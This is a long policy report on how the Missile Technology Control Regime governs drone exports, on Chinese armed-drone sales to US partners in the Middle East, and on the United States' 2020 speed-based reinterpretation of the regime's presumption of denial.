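# Chinese drone sales and the loosening of US drone export rules under the Missile Technology Control Regime

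## How the missile control rules apply to drones, and where China stands

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement through which 35 governments restrain exports of missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its definitions also cover large drones, which made it hard for the United States to sell large armed drones. Meanwhile China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to US partners such as Jordan, Iraq and Saudi Arabia. American officials then cited those sales as a reason to loosen the MTCR's rules on drones.

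### Where the thresholds came from

In November 1982 the Reagan administration made it US policy to hinder the spread of foreign missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons, and Washington opened talks with the other G7 members. The seven governments agreed on the main parameters by 1985 and announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) on 16 April 1987. This chronology comes from *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a policy brief by Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Karako wants to remove the regime's limits on close allies, but credits it with slowing or rolling back missile programmes in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil.

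The rules depend mainly on two thresholds, a payload of 500 kg and a range of 300 km. Speier (1995) traced both to a Pentagon working group that met on 3 June 1983, in *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, a first-hand history of the negotiations written after leaving the Defense Department. A staff member in the nonproliferation group at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear power was likely to develop would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg. The working group chose a figure near the low end of that estimate. It based the range on Korea, the most compact theatre to which such missiles might spread. A commander there would want to hit targets well beyond the demilitarised zone from launchers kept well behind it, which required a range of about 300 km.

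The working group also proposed an accuracy test of 10 km, roughly the miss distance at which a spread-out city would start to escape the effects of a 20-kiloton bomb. The current definition of a complete missile or drone omits that test and uses only payload and range.

The people who created the Missile Technology Control Regime were not thinking about aircraft that circle for a day and fire small guided missiles. But a drone's ordinary weapons can together weigh as much as a crude warhead. The American MQ-9 Reaper typically carries two 227 kg bombs and several Hellfire missiles.

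### What the rules ask of governments

The regime consists of a short set of guidelines and a long technical annex, which sorts goods into two categories. Category I, the more restricted, includes complete rockets and drones able to carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, governments apply "a strong presumption to deny" such exports, whatever their purpose, and approve them only on rare occasions. For any approved export, the buyer's government must give binding assurances about use and resale, and the seller's government takes responsibility for ensuring the item serves only its stated end use.

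The guidelines allow exports of finished Category I aircraft on rare occasions, but they rule out any export of Category I production facilities "until further notice", since a buyer with a production line can become a supplier.

Category II covers less sensitive goods, many of them with civilian uses, and governments judge those exports case by case. In January 1993 the members, who had just widened the regime's aim to include chemical and biological weapons, added complete rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 km, whatever their payload. The MTCR therefore covers most sizable military drones, and their category is what matters commercially. A Category II drone faces a presumption of denial only if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends to use it to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

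The regime's rules are a political commitment. Members apply the guidelines through their own laws, and no body punishes breaches. According to the MTCR (2017) handbook, members take all regime decisions by consensus but never decide export licences as a group. One government can therefore block a rule change or the admission of a new member, but it cannot veto another's sale. The guidelines leave each export to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government, a right usually called national discretion. Members tell each other which licences they refuse, and Karako describes a "no undercut" policy under which the others agree not to make a sale that one of them has turned down.

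The presumption of denial has always allowed exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists France, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom, all members of the regime, as buyers of American Category I drones. A Gulf monarchy making the same request was much less likely to get approval.

The MTCR guidelines exempt crewed aircraft, even fighter jets that can carry several tonnes of bombs, including nuclear ones. If the same aircraft is flown by remote control instead, it is treated as a missile for export purposes. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, put this mismatch at the centre of the American case for change and called the regime "gravely out of date" as applied to many drones. The counter-argument is that the 1980s drafters put cruise missiles and drones in one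 definition because a large drone flying one way with a warhead does the same job as a cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service notes that experts have worried for at least 25 years about buyers converting drones in this way, and that RAND studies in 2014 and 2018 played down the danger.

### Sorting four drones

The Chinese drones most relevant here come from China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), the state-owned group that also builds the Long March space rockets. They are called Caihong ("rainbow"), shortened to CH, and Aerospace Long-March International Trade handles their export. The medium-sized CH-4 has a reconnaissance version, the CH-4A, and a strike version, the CH-4B. The larger CH-5 looks almost identical to the Reaper and shares a control system with the CH-3 and CH-4. News reports often group the Caihong series with the Wing Loong series, which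 a different state company, AVIC, makes. According to CSIS's ChinaPower site, the Wing Loong accounted for 53.6 percent of China's drone exports between 2008 and 2018, and the Caihong for 35.4 percent.

Placing any of these aircraft in a category takes more care than reading a brochure. Under the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), payload means everything a drone can carry that does not help keep it flying. For a drone that includes:

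- bombs and missiles, with their fuzes;
- the racks and release gear that hold them, if removable;
- cameras, radars and other mission equipment;
- jammers, decoys and recovery parachutes, if removable.

A drone's published weapon load is only part of its payload under the Missile Technology Control Regime. The regime defines range as the farthest a drone can fly one way on full tanks, at its most economical speed and height, in still air, regardless of how far its control link reaches. This gives a longer range than a pilot would count.

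Governments must also consider whether a user could trade payload against range. An aircraft's takeoff weight is limited, so it can carry more cargo if it carries less fuel, as long as the airframe and mountings can bear the load. Suppose a drone carries 350 kg and enough fuel for fourteen hours. If it could instead carry 500 kg and enough fuel for two or three hours, it would probably still fly 300 km, and a cautious licensing officer would treat it as Category I.

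| Drone | Published load | Range or endurance | Category under the MTCR text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper (US) | About 1,700 kg payload | 27 hours | I |
| Predator XP (US) | Unarmed; payload well under 500 kg | Well over 300 km | II |
| CH-4B (China) | 345 kg of weapons | 14 hours | II on weapon load alone; I is possible |
| CH-5 (China) | 1,200 kg payload | 6,500 to 10,000 km, by the maker's figures | I |

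The Reaper and the CH-5 are easy to classify. CSIS puts the CH-5's payload at 1,200 kg, roughly 500 kg less than the Reaper's, and both are well above the threshold. The CH-5's advertised range depends on an optional heavy-fuel engine, and CSIS suspects that China's control links would keep it under 2,000 km in practice, but neither point affects its category. The Predator XP, by contrast, is an unarmed export version of the older Predator, which General Atomics designed to sell to countries that had no hope of getting a Reaper.

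The CH-4B is hard to classify because its payload may or may not reach 500 kg. *Pakistan receives five CH-4 UAVs from China*, a report by Dominguez for the defence publisher Janes, gives it a weapon load of 345 kg and an endurance of 14 hours, enough to fly more than 300 km at an average of only 22 km/h. To reach 500 kg, it would have to carry another 155 kg, either as sensors, racks and other mission equipment or as cargo in place of fuel. The unarmed CH-4A can fly for 30 hours, which suggests that the design can trade a good deal of weight between fuel and weapons. The published figures do not show whether the airframe could carry a full 500 kg.

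Only the thresholds in that table are official. The placements are inferences from published figures. They follow the MTCR text and do not reflect the later American practice of treating many drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) names the Predator, the Reaper and Northrop Grumman's Global Hawk as drones that the American change affected, but the State Department passage it quotes mentions only a "carefully selected subset" of Category I aircraft. The Congressional Research Service attributes the claim that China exports Category I drones to press reports and outside experts, and does not make the claim itself.

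If the CH-4B belongs in Category II, China could sell it within the guidelines, and an MTCR member could have licensed an armed drone of the same size case by case. The complaint that China benefits from being outside the regime applies much better to the CH-5 than to the CH-4.

Autonomy has almost no effect on how the annex classifies complete drones. Autonomous flight appears in only one definition, a Category II entry for shorter-range aircraft that can spray more than 20 litres of aerosol. That entry reflects concern about chemical and biological attack, and it equally covers aircraft flown by remote control beyond the operator's direct sight. Chinese state media reported that the CH-5's autonomous flight option lets an undergraduate with basic aviation knowledge operate it after a day or two of training, but the CH-5 falls in the same category with or without that option. The annex lists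 flight controls and navigation equipment separately, as components.

### What China has promised

China agreed in 1992 to follow the MTCR guidelines, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it did so without joining the regime. As a non-member, it has no vote in the consensus decisions that set the rules.

China's pledges of 1994 and 2000 were narrower, because they concerned missiles. In a 1994 joint statement with the United States, China undertook not to export ground-to-ground missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km. In November 2000 it said it would not help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and it promised to publish export rules. It published them in August 2002, with a control list that largely tracked the MTCR annex. Of China's pledges, only the general undertaking of 1992 covers a drone like the CH-5. That undertaking has the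 same loophole that MTCR members have, because the guidelines leave the final decision to the seller.

China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members did not reach consensus that year, and China has remained outside. The United States doubted that Beijing controlled what its companies sold, a doubt that dated back to at least 1993. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) cites *New York Times* coverage from May of that year, in which US aides said China was breaking its missile pledge, and from August, when Washington cut off some high-technology exports as a penalty.

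State Department compliance reports have continued to accuse Chinese entities of supplying MTCR-controlled goods to missile programmes in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan. In 2023 and 2024, Washington imposed sanctions on several Chinese suppliers over Pakistan's ballistic missiles. Beijing says it enforces its export laws strictly, and it rejects sanctions that lack the backing of the UN Security Council. This reply concerns state policy and who has the right to impose sanctions, so it does not fully answer the American accusations, which are mostly about companies and components.

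Beijing cites three principles from its export regulations for arms sales, including drones: a sale should serve the buyer's legitimate self-defence, not harm regional peace, and not interfere in the buyer's internal affairs. None of these principles limits payload or range.

### The Chinese controls of November 2026

China's newest drone export rules took effect on 18 November 2026, a month after the commerce ministry, the customs administration and the military's Equipment Development Department jointly issued them. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署 中央军委装备发展部公告2026年第49号* (2026), or Announcement No. 49, requires a licence for goods including drones that can fly beyond the operator's natural sight for three hours or more, any drone with a range of at least 300 km, autopilots made for drones, drone engines above 16 kW, and radio equipment that lets one station control more than ten aircraft.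 It also covers software and know-how for swarm control and for navigation without satellites.

China's rules partly resemble the MTCR. Their 300 km threshold matches the regime's Category II threshold for complete drones. The Chinese threshold for spraying drones is looser, at 80 litres against the MTCR's 20, which exempts many farm drones. The announcement has no equivalent of the MTCR's 500 kg payload test or its strong presumption of denial. In Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that China would approve applications that meet the requirements, and gave non-proliferation as one of the aims. In *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), a report for the state-run *Global Times*, the researcher Zhou Mi says more bluntly that export controls do not amount to a ban.

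The rules can still have a practical effect, because some of the listed engines go into the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that destroys itself when it strikes and that Russia assembles in Tatarstan. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) quotes Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, thanking Beijing for the step but noting that it left out some critical components. Exports to the United States already faced stricter controls. MLex's *China orders stricter review of dual-use drone exports to US* (2026) reports that since 5 August Chinese officials have reviewed every export of listed drones and parts to the country case by case, with no simplified licences.

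The November controls cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. China's Ministry of Commerce issued them under the country's dual-use regulations, updated the dual-use list to match, and told exporters to apply to the commerce authorities. The announcement contains no provision on military drones. Under Chinese law, weapons exports need separate licences from the defence-industry and military authorities and go through a small set of approved trading companies. An armed CH-4 exported to a foreign air force goes through that military channel, which the November rules did not change.

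## Chinese drone sales to US partners and the argument built on them

### Jordan's request and Hunter's letters

In spring 2014 General Atomics, the San Diego company that makes the Predator and Reaper drones, applied for licences to market its unarmed Predator XP to Jordan and many other countries. A licence would only have let the company open talks. The Obama administration refused the Jordanian application on 28 October 2014, according to UAS Vision's *No Predators for Jordan*, a reprint of a *Foreign Policy* report. The only public explanation came second-hand, from an aide to Representative Duncan Hunter, a California Republican whose San Diego-area district was home to General Atomics. In Fox News' *Judy Miller*, the aide says the State Department had in effect decided that Jordan was not a strong enough ally to receive the technology. A department official declined to discuss the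 licence but called Jordan "an invaluable ally".

The refusal became public on 5 February 2015, when Hunter wrote to President Obama asking him to reverse it immediately. Defense News' *Rep. Hunter to Obama* (2015) reports that the Islamic State had released a video that week showing its fighters burning a captured Jordanian pilot alive. King Abdullah had been in Washington asking for precision munitions, aircraft parts and night-vision equipment.

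Twelve days after Hunter's letter, the State Department published a summary of a new drone export policy but kept the policy itself classified. The policy kept the strong presumption of denial for Category I drones and the case-by-case review of every sale, and it added conditions. Manufacturers had to sell the most sensitive drones, including armed ones, through the US government instead of directly, and a buyer might have to accept American monitoring of their use. Every buyer had to agree to four principles: obey international law, use force only where that law allows it, carry out no unlawful surveillance or violence against its own people, and train operators to reduce unintended harm. Many news reports said the policy opened the market, but the Arms Control Association's *Exercising Restraint?* (2015) argues that it loosened nothing, because every earlier restriction still applied,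 and that the change was a clearer public account of how officials decide.

Hunter and 22 other House members, all but one of them Republicans, brought China into the argument on 9 March, when they warned Obama that Jordan would turn to Chinese drones, The Washington Times (2015) reported. Instead of the aircraft refused in October, they asked for armed MQ-1 Predators, which Jordanian F-16 pilots would fly while the US Air Force kept ownership and General Atomics handled maintenance, launch and recovery. Hunter told a House hearing that a loan would get round two obstacles to a sale: US arms-export regulations and Washington's commitment to keep Israel's forces ahead of its neighbours'. Defense Secretary Ash Carter replied that officials were looking at the idea.

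On 14 May Hunter wrote again, now claiming that China was in Jordan to discuss the "urgent sale" of armed drones. In the letter, which The Washington Times quoted, he argued that a purchase would open a new market to China and make it harder for Jordan to operate with US forces. Defense One's *China May Be Selling Armed Drones to Jordan* cites a congressional staffer who said the information came from "very high placed" Jordanian sources. The same article names General Atomics as Hunter's largest campaign contributor overall and second-largest in 2014, and says that he requested $26 million in earmarks for the company in 2010. The loan would also have brought the company maintenance work. Hunter was right that Jordan would buy Chinese drones, but he had a strong interest in the American alternative, and outsiders had little other evidence for judging his warning.

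Assistant Secretary Julia Frifield replied for the State Department on 11 August, in a letter reported by The Washington Times. She wrote that the MTCR meant "an international commitment to a presumption of denial" for drones with the range and payload of a Predator or a Reaper. She also wrote that no other partner in the region had received those armed aircraft, and that Jordan was getting plenty of other help, including 300 munitions for its F-16s and $1 billion a year in security and economic aid. Later that month, China publicised the first flight of CASC's CH-5. Hunter then wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that Jordan was interested in buying the CH-5 if it could not have the Reaper, Gould reported for Defense News.

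Jordan bought the smaller CH-4B. Its air force acquired six in 2016, with laser-guided missiles, guided bombs and satellite links, and displayed the type at an Amman arms fair in May 2018. By that November it had told the trade press it was unhappy with the drones' performance. On 3 June 2019 it put all six up for sale, according to UAS Vision's *Jordan Sells Off Chinese UAVs*, a reprint of a Janes report.

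Disappointment was probably not Jordan's only motive for selling its CH-4Bs. The air force's chief of aircraft supply spoke of downsizing and of a common configuration that would be easier to sustain. The same notice offered 23 other aircraft, and Oliver's *Jordan aims to balance books with aircraft sale* describes a country short of money that wanted to keep its F-16s flying. The National Interest's *One Nation Is Selling Off Its Chinese Combat Drones* (2019) suggests that Jordan still hoped for American drones. But Jordan would have had less reason to sell the CH-4Bs, the newest aircraft on the list, if it had been satisfied with them. They were only about three years old, while the six light helicopters on the list averaged nearly 31, and the air force kept its Camcopter surveillance drones.

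### Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

Iraq bought at least four CH-4s in 2015 after failing to complete a deal for Predators, according to findings from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, reported in the South China Morning Post's *China fills gap left by US in Middle East military drone market*. Between October 2015 and February 2018, the drones reportedly carried out at least 260 strikes on the Islamic State, including on vehicle bombs that threatened Iraqi troops, according to The War Zone's *Only One Of Iraq’s Chinese CH-4B Drones Is Mission Capable*.

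Saudi Arabia also bought CH-4s and wanted to build them. According to Breaking Defense's *China’s Eating Up US Drone Market; U.S. Troops At Risk*, China signed an agreement to set up a Saudi plant for up to 300 drones, some of them in Category I. The plant was meant for the CH-4, but analysts at RAND, a US research organisation, thought it might also make the CH-5. Because the MTCR guidelines rule out all exports of Category I production facilities, a CH-5 line would have been harder to reconcile with China's 1992 pledge than a sale of finished aircraft.

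The United Arab Emirates (UAE) failed to get armed Predators too, and then bought two models of AVIC's Wing Loong. Some outlets also list it as a buyer of the CH-4, which a different company makes. Jack Watling of RUSI says in CNBC's *Pentagon is scrambling as China ‘sells the hell out of’ armed drones* (2019) that the UAE began buying from China after the United States refused.

### How much of the market China took

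China delivered 10 armed drones to two countries in 2009–13 and 153 to 13 countries in 2014–18, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2018* (Wezeman, Fleurant and colleagues, 2019). The 13 included Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The United States delivered three armed drones in the earlier period and five in the later one, all to the United Kingdom.

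Those figures leave out unarmed drones, which made up most American exports of large models. They also combine CASC's aircraft with AVIC's. Counts for individual buyers are less reliable. According to CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*, drawn from SIPRI, Saudi Arabia received 19.3 percent of the 181 drones China exported through 2018, or about 35. *Wings Along the BRI*, by Alden, Krol and colleagues, puts the Saudi total at 70.

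In a defence law for fiscal year 2017, Congress ordered an independent assessment of what this trade meant for US security. RAND (2018) produced it for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. RAND counted ten countries operating Category I drones and more than 15 operating models just below the threshold, according to C4ISRNET's *Strict export regulations may be costing US industry billions in foreign sales*. It concluded that the MTCR had limited the spread of large drones but that sales by non-members had "significantly eroded" its effect. China had sold advanced drones to at least nine countries, including Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, whose requests to the United States and Israel had run into export controls. According to the Center for Public Integrity, RAND did not object to looser American rules, reasoning that tight ones might push allies towards other sellers and so undermine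 joint operations.

In *Who's prone to drone?* (2022), Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann tested whether China's arrival as a supplier changed which countries owned armed drones. They built a dataset of countries' efforts to get armed drones from 1994 to 2019 and looked for traits that predicted which countries pursued and obtained them. Until 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely both to seek armed drones and to get them. They argue that Chinese supply removed a barrier that had mainly held back non-democracies. Security threats such as terrorism also mattered, and countries seeking status were more likely to pursue the technology.

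The numbers behind this are small. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020), by the same scholars, reports that three countries had armed drones before 2011 and 18 more obtained them by 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought from China. The timing strongly suggests that Chinese supply mattered, but a comparison across countries and years cannot show what Jordan or Iraq would have done if the United States had offered them armed drones.

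### How far the MTCR stood in the way

Frifield's explanation fits the Reaper, a Category I aircraft, but not the Predator XP, which falls in Category II. General Atomics had already announced State Department approval to export the Predator XP more widely, including to the Middle East, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. By April 2017 the United States had sold it to the UAE, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Neither Jordan nor the UAE belongs to the MTCR. Washington could therefore have approved the Jordanian licence in 2014 within the regime's rules, and the reason Hunter's aide relayed, Jordan's standing as an ally, was a matter of US policy.

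The armed Predator is a less clear case. Frifield put it under the presumption of denial with the Reaper, but it is in the same general size class as the CH-4B, which an MTCR member could perhaps have licensed as a Category II drone. It is hard to defend reading the payload rule strictly for the American aircraft and leniently for its Chinese rival, and part of the Chinese advantage may have come from that inconsistency.

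Other members found ways to export drones within the rules. Inkstick's *Unmanned and Uncontrolled* points out that Turkey designed its Bayraktar drone to fit Category II to make it easier to export. Italy planned to sell a long-range drone to the UAE, and Germany was developing one with Qatar. Washington could also have used its national discretion to approve sales, as it had for European allies. But the Obama administration did not support Jordanian and Emirati requests for the Reaper, or an Emirati request for an unarmed maritime version, according to a 2017 letter from Hunter quoted in The Washington Times (2017).

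The MTCR was thus a real obstacle to selling Reapers, a doubtful one to selling armed Predators, and no obstacle to selling the Predator XP. Concern for Israel's military edge and the administration's caution about armed drones in general would have remained obstacles even without the regime.

### What the sales cost the United States

Supporters of looser rules argued that by refusing to export drones, the United States lost sales, influence, smoother joint operations and a say over how drones were used. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017) wanted the United States to treat drones more like ordinary aircraft and sell them to close partners that accepted the 2015 principles. Writing for the Mitchell Institute (2020), an airpower think tank, Heather Penney went further and urged Congress to define drones as aircraft, so that the MTCR would no longer cover them for US export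 purposes. Penney's main case study was Jordan.

The evidence that the United States lost drone sales to China is fairly good. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Egypt together took about 57 percent of the drones China exported through 2018, and all three were already large customers for American weapons. Jordan, Iraq and the UAE had sought American drones before they bought Chinese ones. In his 2017 letter, Hunter put the value of Reaper sales to Jordan and the UAE at $1 billion. But armed drones were a small part of the arms trade, making up less than 0.4 percent of global arms transfers in 2014–18 by SIPRI's measure. Some of China's sales also took no business from General Atomics. Alden and colleagues list Sudan and Myanmar among the buyers, and Washington would have been very unlikely to arm either.

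Looser MTCR rules would not remove every reason to buy Chinese drones. RUSI describes them as significantly cheaper than American ones, although price looks secondary for Jordan and Iraq, since both asked for the more expensive American aircraft first. Speed also mattered. Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said in 2018 that some allies bought Russian or Chinese weapons because they could get them quickly, even knowing that the equipment might fail "80 to 90 percent of the time". She was talking about arms sales in general and gave no data. Still, slow paperwork is a separate problem from a presumption of denial, and Washington could fix it without changing the MTCR.

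Penney's best evidence on joint operations is an American drone operator's story. The operator had to take over tracking a truck from an ally whose drone could not share data with the US Reaper. The ally read out coordinates over the phone, and the Americans could not find the truck in city traffic. With a compatible drone, the operator could click on the partner's video feed and point the camera at the same spot. The problem is plausible, but any incompatible drone would cause it, including a European or Israeli one. Penney also warns that Chinese drones could give Beijing a way into coalition networks. Keeping them off those networks reduces that risk but makes cooperation harder. Some mixing of Chinese and American drones was happening anyway. RAND's report described satellite photos of Chinese CH-4s at a Saudi airport from which the UAE flew its American Predators.

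American and Chinese sales differed most clearly in their conditions on use. RUSI found that Beijing followed only two rules, to deal only with governments and to prioritize counterterrorism. The United States could attach the 2015 principles to its sales and back them with its control of spare parts and ammunition. Even France at one point needed American permission to deploy armed Reapers, according to Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. In Defense News' *Hunter Renews Call for UAV Sales to Jordan* (2015), Hunter proposed a lease with American contractors on site "so we know what's happening".

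The argument is weak on enforcement. The Stimson Center noted in 2017 that nobody had explained how Washington would monitor compliance with the principles, and it recommended asking Jordan and the UAE in advance how they would choose targets and investigate civilian deaths. Conditions may also deter buyers. A government that prefers Chinese drones because nobody supervises their use will not switch to supervised American ones. If Washington drops the supervision to win the order, American sales would no longer bring the oversight this part of the argument relies on. Saudi Arabia also received 56 combat aircraft from the United States in 2014–18, so Chinese drones were a small part of its capacity for air strikes.

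The claim about influence is the hardest to measure. Randall Schriver, then an assistant secretary of defense, said China could use the sales to build closer military ties and win future access. As a rough check, the table compares Alden and colleagues' drone counts with SIPRI's figures for the American share of each buyer's major weapons imports.

| Buyer | Chinese armed drones | US share of major arms imports, 2014–18 |
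|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 70 | 68% |
| Egypt | 60 | 19% |
| UAE | 40 | 64% |
| Iraq | 12 | 47% |
| Jordan | 6 | 30% |

The United States was the largest arms supplier to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Iraq. The only countries that sold more than it did to Egypt or Jordan were France and Russia in Egypt and the Netherlands in Jordan. American arms exports to the Middle East grew by 134 percent between 2009–13 and 2014–18, while only 6.1 percent of China's arms exports went to the region. Sales volumes do not measure intelligence access or political goodwill, but they show no sign that buying Chinese drones led these countries to turn away from the United States. Jordan was receiving new Black Hawk helicopters and having an Alabama firm upgrade its Cobras in the same year that it offered its Chinese CH-4B drones for sale.

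The early record of the CH-4 is evidence against Penney's argument that a first sale could grow into a lasting Chinese advantage because drones stay in service for decades. Algeria reportedly decided against the CH-4 after two crashed during testing in 2013 and 2014, and Jordan wanted to get rid of its fleet within about three years. In Iraq, a US inspector general found that only one of more than ten CH-4s was fully mission capable at the end of June 2019, because of unspecified maintenance problems. Iraqi surveillance flights by fixed-wing aircraft had halved in a year.

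Chinese workmanship may not fully explain why Iraq struggled to keep its Chinese drones in the air. Iraq also had more than ten ScanEagles, smaller American-made surveillance drones, which had flown only two sorties since March, after a maintenance contract lapsed and crews ran into signal interference. An American Predator would also have needed a steady supply of parts and technicians. Hunter's loan proposal might have earned General Atomics money, but it included both.

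## The 2020 change in how the United States reads the rules

### The attempt to change the regime itself

The United States first tried to loosen the drone rules by persuading the other MTCR members to rewrite them. In *Remarks for CNS-ACA MTCR 30th Year Event*, Van Diepen (2018) recalls that the members had already rejected an American proposal, made more than a decade earlier, to take certain drones out of Category I. Van Diepen, who had worked on the MTCR and US missile policy for some 22 years, thought they were right to reject it.

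The second attempt began in October 2017 at the regime's plenary meeting in Dublin, where US officials circulated a white paper proposing to add speed to the tests of payload and range. Drones slower than a set limit would drop from Category I to Category II. British officials told campaigners from Drone Wars (2017) and three other groups that nobody had yet agreed on the limit and that the technical talks might take several years.

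Sources give different figures for that limit. Defense News' *Here’s how the Trump administration could make it easier to sell military* (2017) put it at 650 km/h, citing several people who knew of the talks, but a State Department official would not confirm any number. Ford, the assistant secretary of state who later led the campaign, gives 800 km/h for Washington's formal proposal of March 2018 and 700 km/h for a later compromise. These figures may describe successive drafts. A limit of 650 km/h would have been high enough for uncrewed versions of the fast helicopters that American firms were developing, while jet-powered designs such as Northrop Grumman's X-47B would have stayed in Category I.

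The March 2018 proposal also defined "cruise missile" and included a method for measuring a drone's speed, according to the Congressional Research Service. The method used the speed an aircraft must never exceed, a figure that airworthiness standards already require, so exporters and licensing officers would not have to argue over test flights. Cruise missiles, production facilities and the technology for building complete drones would have stayed under the old rules. The 700 km/h version also left out drones designed for stealth.

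While those talks went on, the Trump administration replaced Obama's 2015 drone policy in April 2018 with one that let companies sell some drones directly to foreign governments, without the slower government-to-government process. Buyers of Category I drones still had to consult Washington periodically about how they used them, and the presumption of denial stayed in place. An industry source told Mehta and Insinna (2020) that officials had been very slow to implement the policy and that it had opened few new countries to American sales.

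American officials argued for the MTCR proposal at five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries. They brought a revised version to the second plenary, in Auckland in October 2019, but again got no consensus. Ford (2020), in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR*, accused an unnamed member of "reflexive opposition to anything the United States proposes", and Mehta and Insinna report that Ford later indicated that he meant Russia. In 2017, Michael Horowitz, the political scientist whose work on drone proliferation appears above, had told Defense News that Russia might block the change for geopolitical reasons and that the United States could then apply a speed limit on its own.

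Russia may not have been the only obstacle. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) blames competing economic and nonproliferation interests among the members, and a disconnect between their technical experts and political representatives. The MTCR keeps its deliberations confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many governments would have agreed if Russia had.

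### The decision of 24 July 2020

On 24 July 2020 the White House announced that President Trump would use national discretion to do alone what the members had not agreed to do together. Under the new policy, US officials handle a proposed export in four steps:

1. They check whether the drone meets the Category I definition. If it does not, the new policy makes no difference to it.
2. They look at its maximum airspeed. At 800 km/h or more, the strong presumption of denial still applies.
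3. If the drone is slower and is not a cruise missile, the United States uses its national discretion to treat the presumption as overcome. This holds for the whole class of slower drones, whoever the buyer is.
4. They judge the export case by case, as they would for a Category II drone, and may still refuse it.

| Aircraft | Speed | Treatment after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | 370 km/h, cruising | Case by case |
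| RQ-4 Global Hawk | 575 km/h, cruising | Case by case |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | Above 800 km/h | Strong presumption of denial |

The two drone speeds, from Mehta and Insinna, are cruising speeds. The test uses maximum speed, but the Reaper is so far below the limit that the difference hardly matters. The Global Hawk is closer to the limit, though both reporters name it among the drones that benefit. According to SIPRI, the Tomahawk can carry 500 kg for more than 1,000 km, which puts it well inside Category I. It fails the speed test, based on Ford's statement that all known cruise missiles fly faster than 800 km/h.

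The policy excludes cruise missiles by type as well as by speed. Ford says this is why Washington went back to 800 km/h after offering 700 km/h in the negotiations. In his account, the lower limit would have left a wider margin below the speed of cruise missiles, but the policy did not need that margin because it excluded them anyway. The exclusion by type would matter if someone built a slow cruise missile. The March 2018 proposal defined the term "cruise missile", but the White House statement does not, and neither does the State Department's, *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy* (Ortagus, 2020).

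A good deal stayed as it was:

- the text of the MTCR guidelines and annex;
- the commitments of the other 34 members;
- the ban on exporting Category I production facilities;
- end-use assurances from buyers, with American monitoring where Washington thinks it appropriate;
- the condition that a buyer may not arm an unarmed drone without American permission.

Exporters still needed the same licences. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System Export Policy* describes the change as removing "a major restriction" without altering the licensing requirements. Ford stressed that ending the presumption of denial had not created a presumption of approval. The industry source who had complained about the 2018 policy expected companies to keep hitting "brick walls", for example when the State Department decided that a sale would upset a regional military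 balance. Washington had already refused Jordan a drone in 2014 that was not subject to the presumption of denial.

### The Commerce Department rule

The State Department controls exports of military drones, and the Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use drones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (2021) amended Commerce's regulations on 12 January 2021. For Category I drones slower than 800 km/h, officials now consider whether the export would support weapons of mass destruction or military activities contrary to US security, and whether someone might divert the drone to such uses. The strong presumption of denial still applies if the buyer intends the drone to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

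The bureau expected only about 20 more licence applications a year, because few American commercial drones were large enough to qualify. The rule mattered little for the Reaper, because its exports go through the State Department.

The change was broader for components. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *UAV Policy Update* explains that the looser review applies to drones of any origin and to controlled parts for them. An American supplier could therefore apply under it to sell parts for a large drone built abroad. The rule also covers controlled items for designing, developing and producing such drones. Ford had said that Washington would keep refusing to export production facilities, or the technology for making complete Category I drones. The new regulatory note does not repeat that exception, so officials would have to enforce it through case-by-case decisions.

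### Is a presumption rebuttable for a whole class?

Ford defended the decision as a correct reading of the existing guidelines. Most observers had treated the MTCR's presumption as a ban, which he called a "category mistake". He argued that the drafters wrote a flat ban where they wanted one, on exporting production facilities, and that a presumption nobody can overcome is just an ordinary rule. He compared the MTCR's presumption to the presumption of innocence, which would make criminal justice impossible if evidence could never overcome it.

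Even Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, one of the decision's main critics, agreed with him on that point. She told Mehta and Insinna that a presumption of denial "is not a 'no'" and only means that a seller has to work harder to get approval.

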